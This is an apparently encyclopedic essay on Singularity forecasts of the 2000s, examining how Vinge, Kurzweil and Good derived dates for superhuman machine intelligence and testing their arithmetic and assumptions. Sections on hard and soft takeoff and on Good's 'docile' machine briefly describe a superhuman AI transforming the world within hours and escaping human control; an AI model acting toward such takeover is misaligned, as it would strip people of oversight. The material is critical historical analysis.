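# Singularity Forecasts of the 2000s: When Superhuman Intelligence and Radical Life Extension Were Expected, and How the Dates Were Used in Politics

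## What was forecast, and who was forecasting

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier models of the future fail. Such a mind could be a machine or an enhanced human being, and it would surpass people in every intellectual field. The best-known dates came from two American writers. Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, thought medicine could bring ageing under control within a few decades.

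Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. Kurzweil was an inventor who began charting technology trends in the 1970s, after deciding that most inventions fail because of bad timing. During the 2000s, people outside a small circle of enthusiasts began using these dates in arguments about public debt, climate policy, the regulation of research and the funding of medicine. The forecasters used "singularity" for several different events, so a date was of little use in these arguments unless everyone knew which event it referred to.

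### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. In his one-sentence summary, these made history seem to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

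Kurzweil puts this sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary of a conversation he did not date. Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter kept in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ulam Obituary* file, that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, which suggests a conversation about civilisation in general. To Vinge, too, von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Von Neumann's own essay *Can We Survive Technology?* fits this reading, since the crisis it describes comes from an industrial revolution that has run out of geographical and political room. His remark is a notable early use of the word "singularity", but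 it contains no forecast about machine intelligence.

The idea of superhuman machines developed separately. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, starts one line of thought with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed how this would happen. People would build a machine good enough to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. Later writers repeat the version in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

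1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, so that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make.

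The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which implies that the machines produced by research could do the research themselves. Good did not show that each improvement would be as easy to find as the last. If each generation of machines had to work much harder than the one before for a smaller gain, the process would slow down. The argument concerns what happens after the first ultraintelligent machine is built, and it gives no date for that.

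Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which had ended by the time Kurzweil's book appeared. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge reprints this condition, but Kurzweil, who uses the same passage as an epigraph, ends the quotation just before it.

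### Two meanings of the Singularity

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He listed four ways it might arrive. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly.

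Vinge expected a rupture by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each design in the real world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests at far higher speed would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. It could also create minds more intelligent than itself, in less time than its own creation took. Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, all the previous rules would be thrown away, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". He said that science-fiction writers had already noticed the problem in their own work, where their most careful extrapolations now ended at an opaque wall.

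In his book, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He also describes it as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and human technology, after which there will be no distinction between human and machine. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. In his questions and answers about the book, he calls the arrival of human-level machines "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which comes when progress has become too fast for unenhanced humans to follow.

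Vinge and Kurzweil both considered combining human and machine intelligence. Vinge devoted a good part of his essay to amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces, which he thought was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than artificial intelligence alone. The two men differ over what counts as the singularity. Vinge's forecast fails if 2030 passes and no mind has surpassed people, whatever other technology has appeared. Kurzweil's date is harder to check, because the "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" he predicted has no obvious threshold.

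Vinge and Kurzweil also differ over how much anyone can know about what comes after the singularity. Both compare that future to a place we cannot see into. Vinge concludes that we must discard our existing models, but Kurzweil points out that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one, and he describes life after 2045 at length.

Kurzweil illustrates the singularity metaphor with the function *y* = 1/*x*, whose value grows past every finite limit as *x* approaches zero. An exponential curve, by contrast, keeps getting steeper but has a finite value on every date. Kurzweil himself says that the growth rates will stay finite and only look vertical to unenhanced people. No year on an exponential curve is mathematically special, so a forecaster has to choose the level of capability that counts as the Singularity and then find when the curve reaches it.

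By the end of the decade, people also often used "the singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion itself, as the philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had complained in 2007 that the term's various meanings contradicted one another. Steady, predictable acceleration of Kurzweil's kind is hard to reconcile with a sudden jump in intelligence, or with a future that nobody can foresee.

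### The other terms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. Kurzweil describes the law as the shrinking of transistors, which lets engineers double the price-performance of electronics each year. Price-performance, or computing per dollar, need not grow at the same rate as the number of components Moore counted.

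Kurzweil compares machines with brains by counting calculations per second, or cps. Hardware parity is the date at which a computer matches the estimated raw processing power of a human brain. That date depends on the estimate of the brain as much as on the computer, and Vinge reports wide disagreement about the estimate at a 1992 workshop. Hardware parity also leaves out software. Vinge expected programmers to make many false starts, which would delay self-aware machines until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

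The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper by Alan Turing. A machine passes if judges who converse with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. Kurzweil used the test as his marker for human-level intelligence. It does not directly measure whether a machine is more intelligent than every human, and its result depends on how long the judges talk and how hard they probe.

Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life by many decades or without a fixed limit. Kurzweil wrote that people would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He expected biotechnology to slow ageing first and robots the size of blood cells to do the rest. Vinge mentioned immortality only as achievable in the best possible Singularity. De Grey's proposal did not require superhuman intelligence, since he wanted medicine to repair the damage that accumulates in the ageing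 body. A delay in machine intelligence would therefore not by itself change his date, but it would remove much of what Kurzweil's forecast relied on.

### Three events that a date can refer to

A forecast about machine intelligence may give the year a machine becomes as capable as a person, the year a machine becomes more capable than any person, or the year society changes beyond recognition as a result. These events could happen within weeks of one another or generations apart. Readers who treat them as one event can misread the forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil.

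Vinge's and Kurzweil's headline dates make their disagreement look larger than it is, because they refer to different events. Vinge's range is for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil's 2045, fifteen years after the end of that range, is for the transformation of human life. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then to "soar past it", which puts his forecast for greater-than-human intelligence at or just beyond the late end of Vinge's range.

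Although the dates 2029 and 2030 are close, Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed, mainly about how soon the Singularity would follow human-level machine intelligence. Vinge wrote that we would be in the "Post-Human era" a month or two, or a day or two, after the runaway began. Kurzweil expected the transition to take about sixteen years, through a gradual merger in which the nonbiological part of human intelligence would come to predominate during the 2030s.

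| Forecaster | A machine as capable as a person | A mind more capable than any person | Social upheaval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No separate date | More probable than not before the end of the twentieth century | No separate date |
| Vinge | Shortly before the superhuman mind, if machines are the route | 2005 to 2030 | Almost at once |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Soon afterwards | 2045 |

The interval may matter more to a government than any of the dates, because a government can pass laws and see how they work in sixteen years but not in a month.

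### The circle and its venues

In the 1990s much of the discussion about the Singularity took place on e-mail lists among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. The best-known list belonged to a group who called themselves Extropians. One of them, Mark Potts, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the Singularity. Robin Hanson, later an economist, described in the journal *Extropy* in 1994 a world in which engineers learn to copy human minds into computers before they can build artificial ones. Vinge presented his essay in a more official setting, a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

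Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the mailing lists, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He wanted at first to hasten the Singularity, but within a year he had begun to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making it so. The institute, the best-known organisation with "Singularity" in its name, did not forecast dates. It said in a short position statement that it did not know exactly when the intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that artificial intelligence was mainly a software problem, which would need new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law", so it had little faith in the hardware trends from which Vinge and Kurzweil reasoned.

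Kurzweil's 2005 book became a bestseller and brought the subject to the general public, but it came out of the same circle. The expert readers he thanks include Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had published forecasts of his own. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) condensed his case for the magazine *The Futurist*. Five writers responded, two of whom, Terry Grossman and Damien Broderick, had already reviewed material for the book. Authors of the period often read one another's drafts, so their agreement on dates may not be independent confirmation.

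The Singularity Institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private school that opened at a NASA research centre in California.

In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, devoted a special issue to the Singularity. Vinge and Hanson both contributed, Hanson with an article on economics. The science journalist John Horgan called the idea a religious vision. The magazine also asked prominent technologists whether they expected a Singularity, and Gordon Moore answered that it would never happen.

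## Vinge's estimate of 2005 to 2030

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt to write about the Singularity in print. The range of 2005 to 2030 comes from one bracketed sentence in his 1993 essay. The argument leading up to it has four steps.

1. Greater-than-human intelligence could arrive by any of four routes: artificial intelligence, networks, human-computer interfaces or biology.
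2. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware.
3. Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for several decades.
4. Greater-than-human intelligence should therefore arrive within thirty years.

The hardware curve alone does not support the conclusion, because the date also depends on the brain's computing power and on the software. Vinge discussed both later in the essay, and neither question was settled.

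Vinge gave the number of routes as another reason for confidence, which is a good reason if the routes can fail separately. Suppose each of the four had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76 per cent. If they all needed the same advance and so succeeded or failed together, it would be only 30 per cent. Vinge's routes fall between these two cases. Ten years later he added that the biological route also depends indirectly on hardware, so a long stall in hardware would have held back all four.

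### What "surprised" commits him to

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that artificial intelligence enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Someone who always expects a breakthrough "within thirty years" can never be proved wrong, because the deadline keeps moving. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030.

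In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, but he would not have been surprised if it took until 2030. Later writers tended to treat 2030 as a deadline. In the 2008 special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, Horgan wrote that Vinge expected the Singularity no later than 2030. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* gave his forecast as 2023, or 2030 "at the absolute latest".

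Vinge attached no probabilities to the range, and "surprised" could mean different things. If he meant that a Singularity before 2005 and one after 2030 each had less than a one-in-ten chance, he put at least 80 per cent of the probability between those years. If he meant less than one in four, he could have put as little as half of it there. A Singularity in 2035 would count against the forecast on either reading, but much more heavily on the first.

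The 1993 sentence also predicts only when the event would happen if it happens at all. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all". He restated the forecast more strongly in *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), saying he would still be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, provided the world avoided a catastrophe. A Singularity that never came would count against this version. In a later interview, Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he added the condition "if such a development is possible", so a demonstration that superhuman intelligence is impossible would no longer count against the forecast.

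### How far short of a brain were the computers of 1992?

Vinge took his evidence about the brain from "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than living tissue, but they disagreed about how much raw computing power a brain has.

The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 already had at least a thousandth of the power of a human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. Vinge cites a model in which structures inside each neuron act as a computing network of their own. If this minority was right, the computers might have had as little as one ten-billionth of a brain's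 power.

Multiplying computing power by ten takes about 3.32 doublings, so closing a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 10 doublings, and closing a gap of ten orders takes about 33. The table shows when hardware parity would arrive, counting from 1992, if computers kept improving at a constant rate.

| Time for computing power to double | Brain a thousand times as powerful | Brain ten billion times as powerful |
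|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2002 | 2025 |
| 18 months | 2007 | 2042 |
| 2 years | 2012 | 2058 |

If hardware performance doubles every eighteen months, the disagreement about the brain's computing power shifts the date of hardware parity by 35 years, which is longer than Vinge's whole 25-year range. This calculation leaves out any time needed to develop the software.

It may also be too optimistic about the ten-order case. Vinge thought that if neurons turned out to be so powerful, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips. The Singularity might then never come. He expected the same result if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right that computers cannot have minds in the way people do.

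Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years for hardware to match the brain, counted from the workshop, runs from 2002 to 2032. This is close to Vinge's range, which is odd, because Vinge expected thinking machines only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware matched the brain near the end of Moravec's period, machine intelligence would probably arrive after 2030. Vinge's upper limit makes more sense if hardware matched the brain early or if one of the other routes got there first. A person closely linked to a computer, for instance, would supply part of the thinking, so the computer might not need to match a brain.

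The brain's computing power was still in dispute in 2008. Horgan quoted the neurobiologist Steven Rose in the special issue. Rose suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the individual neuron, which might make its total power many orders of magnitude greater than the forecasters assumed.

### The 2003 annotations

In 2003 Vinge added comments to the essay, and they appear alongside the original text in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He still thought the range reasonable, but he wrote that his earlier discussion had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which is that people might build computers with enough raw power and still be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. In that case, programmers would attempt larger and larger projects that software engineering could not handle.

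He put the worry into what he called a semi-whimsical "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows in direct proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, by which he meant its speed, bandwidth and memory. In symbols, with *S* for software, *H* for hardware and *k* for a constant:

*S* = *k* × log *H*

If *k* is 1, logarithms are to base 10, and the computers of 2003 were a million times as effective as some early machine, then their software could have had an effectiveness of at most 6. If hardware doubled in effectiveness every eighteen months until 2030, it would double eighteen times and become about 260,000 times as effective as in 2003. The limit on software would rise from 6 to about 11.4, which is less than double, because each doubling of the hardware adds the same 0.3.

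Under such a law, exponential progress in hardware produces only steady progress in software. Software could eventually pass any given level, including a human one, but each further point of effectiveness would take ten times as much hardware as the last. Good's intelligence explosion would have trouble starting, because the machines would need an enormous increase in computing power to improve themselves modestly. Vinge offered no data for the law and did not say how to measure the effectiveness of software, so nobody could test it as it stood. Still, it shows that he could accept the whole hardware trend and see a way for his forecast to fail.

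The annotations name two trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying biological methods to very large computer networks, so that people might teach a machine or let it develop as an embryo does, without writing out every part of its behaviour. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), given to computing professionals, Vinge mentioned genetic programming and neural nets as long-standing attempts to use such biological methods, and thought that hardware might at last be powerful enough for them. Failure in both areas would have been strong evidence against his forecast, but he did not say how much progress he expected by any particular year.

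### Hard and soft takeoff

In 1993 Vinge wrote as though the world would change within weeks of the first superhuman mind. In the 2003 comments he treated the speed of the change as an open question. The transition to superhuman control would take a few hundred hours in a hard takeoff and decades, perhaps more than a century, in a soft one.

Vinge changed his definitions of hard and soft takeoffs between 2003 and 2005. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) defines a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A five-year transition falls between the two 2003 definitions but is soft under the 2005 ones. Vinge placed Kurzweil and Moravec among the writers who described soft takeoffs.

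Vinge gave two reasons for thinking a hard takeoff was possible, both quoted from his 2008 article in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. The first was that malicious software such as the Slammer worm had shown how fast a program can spread through a network. The second was a comparison he had made before, with early humans, who could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals. He imagined a research group trying different settings of a general theory until one experiment worked, after which the world changed within hours.

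The worm is a weak analogy for most of this. It shows that software can copy itself quickly onto existing machines, but a superhuman mind that wanted to transform the physical world would also have to build things, run experiments or persuade people, and Vinge did not explain how it could do so in a few hours. The comparison with early humans is also weak. Humans changed the world much faster than evolution had, but they still took many thousands of years, and the comparison gives no basis for estimating how much shorter the next transition should be.

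Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which would leave time for planning and experiment. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche, and thought the worst kind might come from an arms race between two countries, each with a secret project. The equivalent of decades of espionage could then take place in the last few hours. He believed that bans on research would not work, so he recommended public work on amplifying human intelligence, hoping that researchers could keep up with events as the runaway approached.

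Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is for the first superhuman intelligence, which would coincide with the social upheaval only if the takeoff is hard. In a soft takeoff, superhuman intelligence could appear in 2029, as Vinge forecast, and society could still be adjusting in 2100. A soft takeoff should also be visible for years beforehand, so a quiet 2025 would count against one due by 2030. It would hardly count against a hard takeoff, which is supposed to arrive without warning.

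### What failure would look like

In April 2005 Vinge warned a USENIX audience against the kind of reasoning he had used in 1993. "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated," he said, and he advised them not to rely on any single grand projection. He preferred to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. Three of his four scenarios depended on whether hardware growth collapsed in a disaster, leveled off, or continued long enough to produce superhuman minds. In the fourth, computers made it possible to enforce the law everywhere. He considered the Singularity the most likely non-disastrous future, but in September he called it "not at all a sure thing".

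Vinge described the levelling off most fully in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He supposed that people never figure out how to "do the software". In this scenario, projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail in increasingly spectacular ways, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Large automation schemes also fail. He noted that human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

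Customers then lose interest in more advanced hardware because nobody can use it properly, and manufacturers improve it more slowly. Moore's law fails even though engineers may not have reached any physical limit. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it needs new generations of computers. Data storage and other simple, regular kinds of hardware are the last to stop improving. People end up with excellent entertainment and huge databases that they lack the software to exploit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was.

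In Vinge's 1993 account, hardware progress stalled because people could not automate hardware design, whereas in the 2007 version it stalls because people no longer want to buy faster hardware. Software is the underlying problem in both accounts, and it eventually slows hardware progress. A critic in 2007 could therefore have looked for falling demand for faster chips or a growing number of abandoned software projects. The second sign would have been hard to judge, because some large projects fail in every decade and Vinge did not say what failure rate would be too high.

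He then considered what might follow over thousands of years. Nuclear war might again become a serious threat, humanity might settle into a long golden age, or civilisation might repeatedly collapse and recover, which he called the "Wheel of Time". According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he considered this last future the most probable. His advice for such worlds included settling space and researching longer life. He said that a Singularity would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, but that planning more than fifty years ahead could be very important without one.

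Throughout the talk, Vinge held that the Singularity was still "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". That could be true even if the Singularity were unlikely. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 40 per cent chance, the Singularity 25 per cent, and two other futures 20 and 15 per cent. The Singularity is then the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but even if the world avoids catastrophe, its chance is only 25 out of 60, or about 42 per cent. Nobody with those beliefs should be surprised if it fails to happen. In 2008, Vinge said he would be surprised if, barring catastrophe, it had not happened by 2030, which requires a much higher probability. He may have held both views, but only the 2008 statement supports the 2030 date.

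### The 2008 defence

Vinge had the last word in the *IEEE Spectrum* issue, after several critics, including the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann 2008) attacked the practice of extrapolating exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge largely agreed that anyone who used trends for outright forecasting was asking for embarrassment. He claimed only that two trends, the growing complexity of life and the improvement of computer hardware, raised the possibility of a Singularity. This is a smaller claim than his 1993 one, which based the thirty-year estimate largely on the hardware trend. If the trend shows only that a Singularity is possible, the year 2030 needs other support, and Vinge did not supply a new derivation.

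Vinge also answered the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that computation might be the wrong way to understand what a brain does. Vinge conceded that such a mistake could stop the whole enterprise, but he thought the relevant research was much broader than formal computation. He borrowed an image from Hanson, who compared the tasks that only humans can do to land above a rising sea. By the end of the twentieth century, machines had reduced a continent of such tasks to a chain of islands. Vinge asked whether any of the remaining tasks would stay beyond machines. Critics can look for a task that stays out of reach while hardware keeps improving, but the image does not specify how fast machines should take over the tasks that remain.

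By this time Vinge had split the network route in two, giving him five routes instead of four. In his Internet Scenario, humanity together with its networks and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In Digital Gaia, the superhuman being is the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. Vinge admitted that the Internet Scenario would leave the most room for argument about whether the Singularity had happened, since there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman mind.

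Vinge's forecast is hard to check, even though it gives two dates, because it is unclear whether a person working with a computer would count. In 1993 he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If that kind of partnership counts, a sympathetic judge in 2030 could declare the forecast fulfilled even if no new kind of mind had appeared. A fair test would need a stricter standard, such as Vinge's 2007 description of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

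At a conference on applied artificial intelligence in July 2010, Vinge (2010) said friends were asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule. He kept his range of 2005 to 2030. Computers had reached petaflops speeds (at least a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second), and he thought hardware was still on the course Moravec had projected. By his reckoning, the levelling off he had described in 1993 as a sign of failure had therefore not appeared. Hardware progress could not settle the doubt he had raised in 2003, because software can fall behind while hardware stays on course. He had also not named anything a machine should be able to do by 2010 if the forecast was right.

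## How Kurzweil arrived at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil derived 2045 from the price of computing, by estimating how much computing power the world would buy in a year and comparing it with the power of all human brains. He derived 2029 from the progress of brain science, arguing that researchers would by then understand the brain well enough to write software that works the same way. He supported both dates with the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed in 2001 and 2005.

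### The law of accelerating returns

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil presented the law as a pattern in all of history, in which important events come closer together as order increases. He thought biological evolution had sped up in this way and that technology continued the process. He expected Moore's law to end by about 2020 and some other technology to carry on the growth in computing power.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, attributed the acceleration to feedback. People use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so the next stage arrives sooner. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money into it, which speeds its progress further. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave computers as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they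 used computers to work out many details of new ones, which automated factories then built.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each offered for $1,000. The chart used a logarithmic scale, on which constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, but Kurzweil's line curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

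The machines on the chart used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil thought that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, and levelling off as it nears its limit. A new technology then takes over, and the combined curve keeps rising. He expected Moore's law, which describes only integrated circuits, to end no later than 2019, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to come next.

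The forecast depends heavily on this claim that a new technology will replace the old one, because both dates fall after Kurzweil expected chips to stop shrinking. His chart contains only four changes of technology, and it cannot show that the next technology will be ready on time. A ten-year gap between technologies would delay every later date by about ten years, even if growth then resumed at its old rate.

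Kurzweil considered the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat until the grass is gone. He answered that technology draws on its own earlier products and on human ingenuity, and that neither runs out. Matter and energy do limit how much computing is possible, but he calculated that nobody would approach those limits this century. Critics of his curves, discussed later, were not satisfied.

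He also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The figure comes from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly through each decade, the total is about 14,800 years. Both numbers are hard to test because progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil calculated 2045 from computing per dollar, which can be measured.

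### Exponential and double-exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles at fixed intervals. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times as large after ten years and about a million times as large after twenty. In double-exponential growth, the intervals get shorter, so the quantity grows more than a thousandfold again in the second ten years.

Kurzweil gives a simple model of this in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

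*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds *N*, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that *N* grows exponentially too:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

Knowledge now grows at a percentage rate proportional to *N*, and because *N* keeps rising, the growth is double exponential. In the appendix, Kurzweil also considered a stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows in proportion to its own square. Knowledge would then become infinite on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. He rejected this model because matter and energy appear to be finite and because his data looked like a double exponential.

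To turn the model into dates, he used a formula that he had fitted to the twentieth-century machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *Y*, then

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((*Y* − 1900)/100) − 11

The table shows what the formula gives.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
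| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 years |

Because the doubling time shortens on this curve, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together, in about 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, $1,000 would not buy that much until about 2066.

The model does not explain the numbers in the formula very well. Kurzweil expected world spending on computers to rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030. According to the model, the growth rate of computing power should also rise tenfold, and the doubling time should fall from about a year to a little over a month. On the fitted curve, the growth rate rises by only about a third over those years. Kurzweil called the starting point of the model a "first-order analysis", and he could reply that extra money buys less and less knowledge. That would make the model more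 realistic, but it would also add diminishing returns to an argument that returns accelerate.

### The calculation of 2045

Kurzweil began by estimating the computing power of one human brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second (cps) in each connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ cps, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book as follows.

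1. Ten billion people (10¹⁰) with brains of 10¹⁶ cps each have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
3. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. This is $1,000 a billion times over, so a year's spending will buy 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, as much as all human brains together.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, so the same yearly spending will buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps.
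5. 10³⁵ is a billion times 10²⁶. The computers that people make in a single year will therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 because he expected machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence a billionfold by the mid-2040s, which he considered a profound expansion of intelligence. He ruled out the early 2030s because he expected machines only to equal human brains by then.

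Kurzweil wrote that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by relatively few years, and the formula supports this. If a brain needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his preferred figure, the year in which $1,000 buys as much computing power as all human brains moves from about 2049 to 2055. Such an error affects Kurzweil's dates less than Vinge's because Kurzweil assumed much faster growth, so the growth rate is the more important assumption to check.

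### How fast would computers have to improve?

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps is a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2031, those doublings must happen within fourteen years, so computing per dollar must double every 5.6 months on average. Kurzweil's appendix gives the 2005 rate as one doubling a year, which is about half the rate required.

Kurzweil expected the rate to rise, but his formula does not raise it that far. On the fitted curve, the doubling time is about ten months in 2031 and eight in 2045. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said he expected computers to become a billion times more powerful in 25 years, or one doubling every ten months. The table places his figure of 10¹⁷ cps for $1,000 in 2031 and shows when the same money would buy 10²⁶ cps at each rate.

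| Rate of improvement after 2031 | Time to double | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| The rate needed for 2045 | 5.6 months | 2045 |
| The rising rate in Kurzweil's formula | 10 months, falling to under 8 | 2053 |
| The rate in the oral history | 10 months | 2056 |
| The rate he gave for 2005, held constant | 12 months | 2061 |

Kurzweil's partial answer is that 10¹⁷ is the low end of his range. He thought $1,000 might buy 10²⁰ cps in the early 2030s if people used specialised chips and the spare capacity of computers on the Internet. From there, twenty doublings are enough, at about eight and a half months each, which is close to the rate in his formula. Other estimates of his fall between the two figures. In a timeline that accompanied an interview in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, $1,000 buys a thousand brains' worth of computing in 2030, or 10¹⁹ cps.

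Kurzweil estimated that a year's production of computing in the early 2030s would total 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps, which he called "roughly equal" to the capacity of all human brains. That description fits only the bottom of the range. If $1,000 buys the higher figure of 10²⁰ cps, a year's production would have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains.

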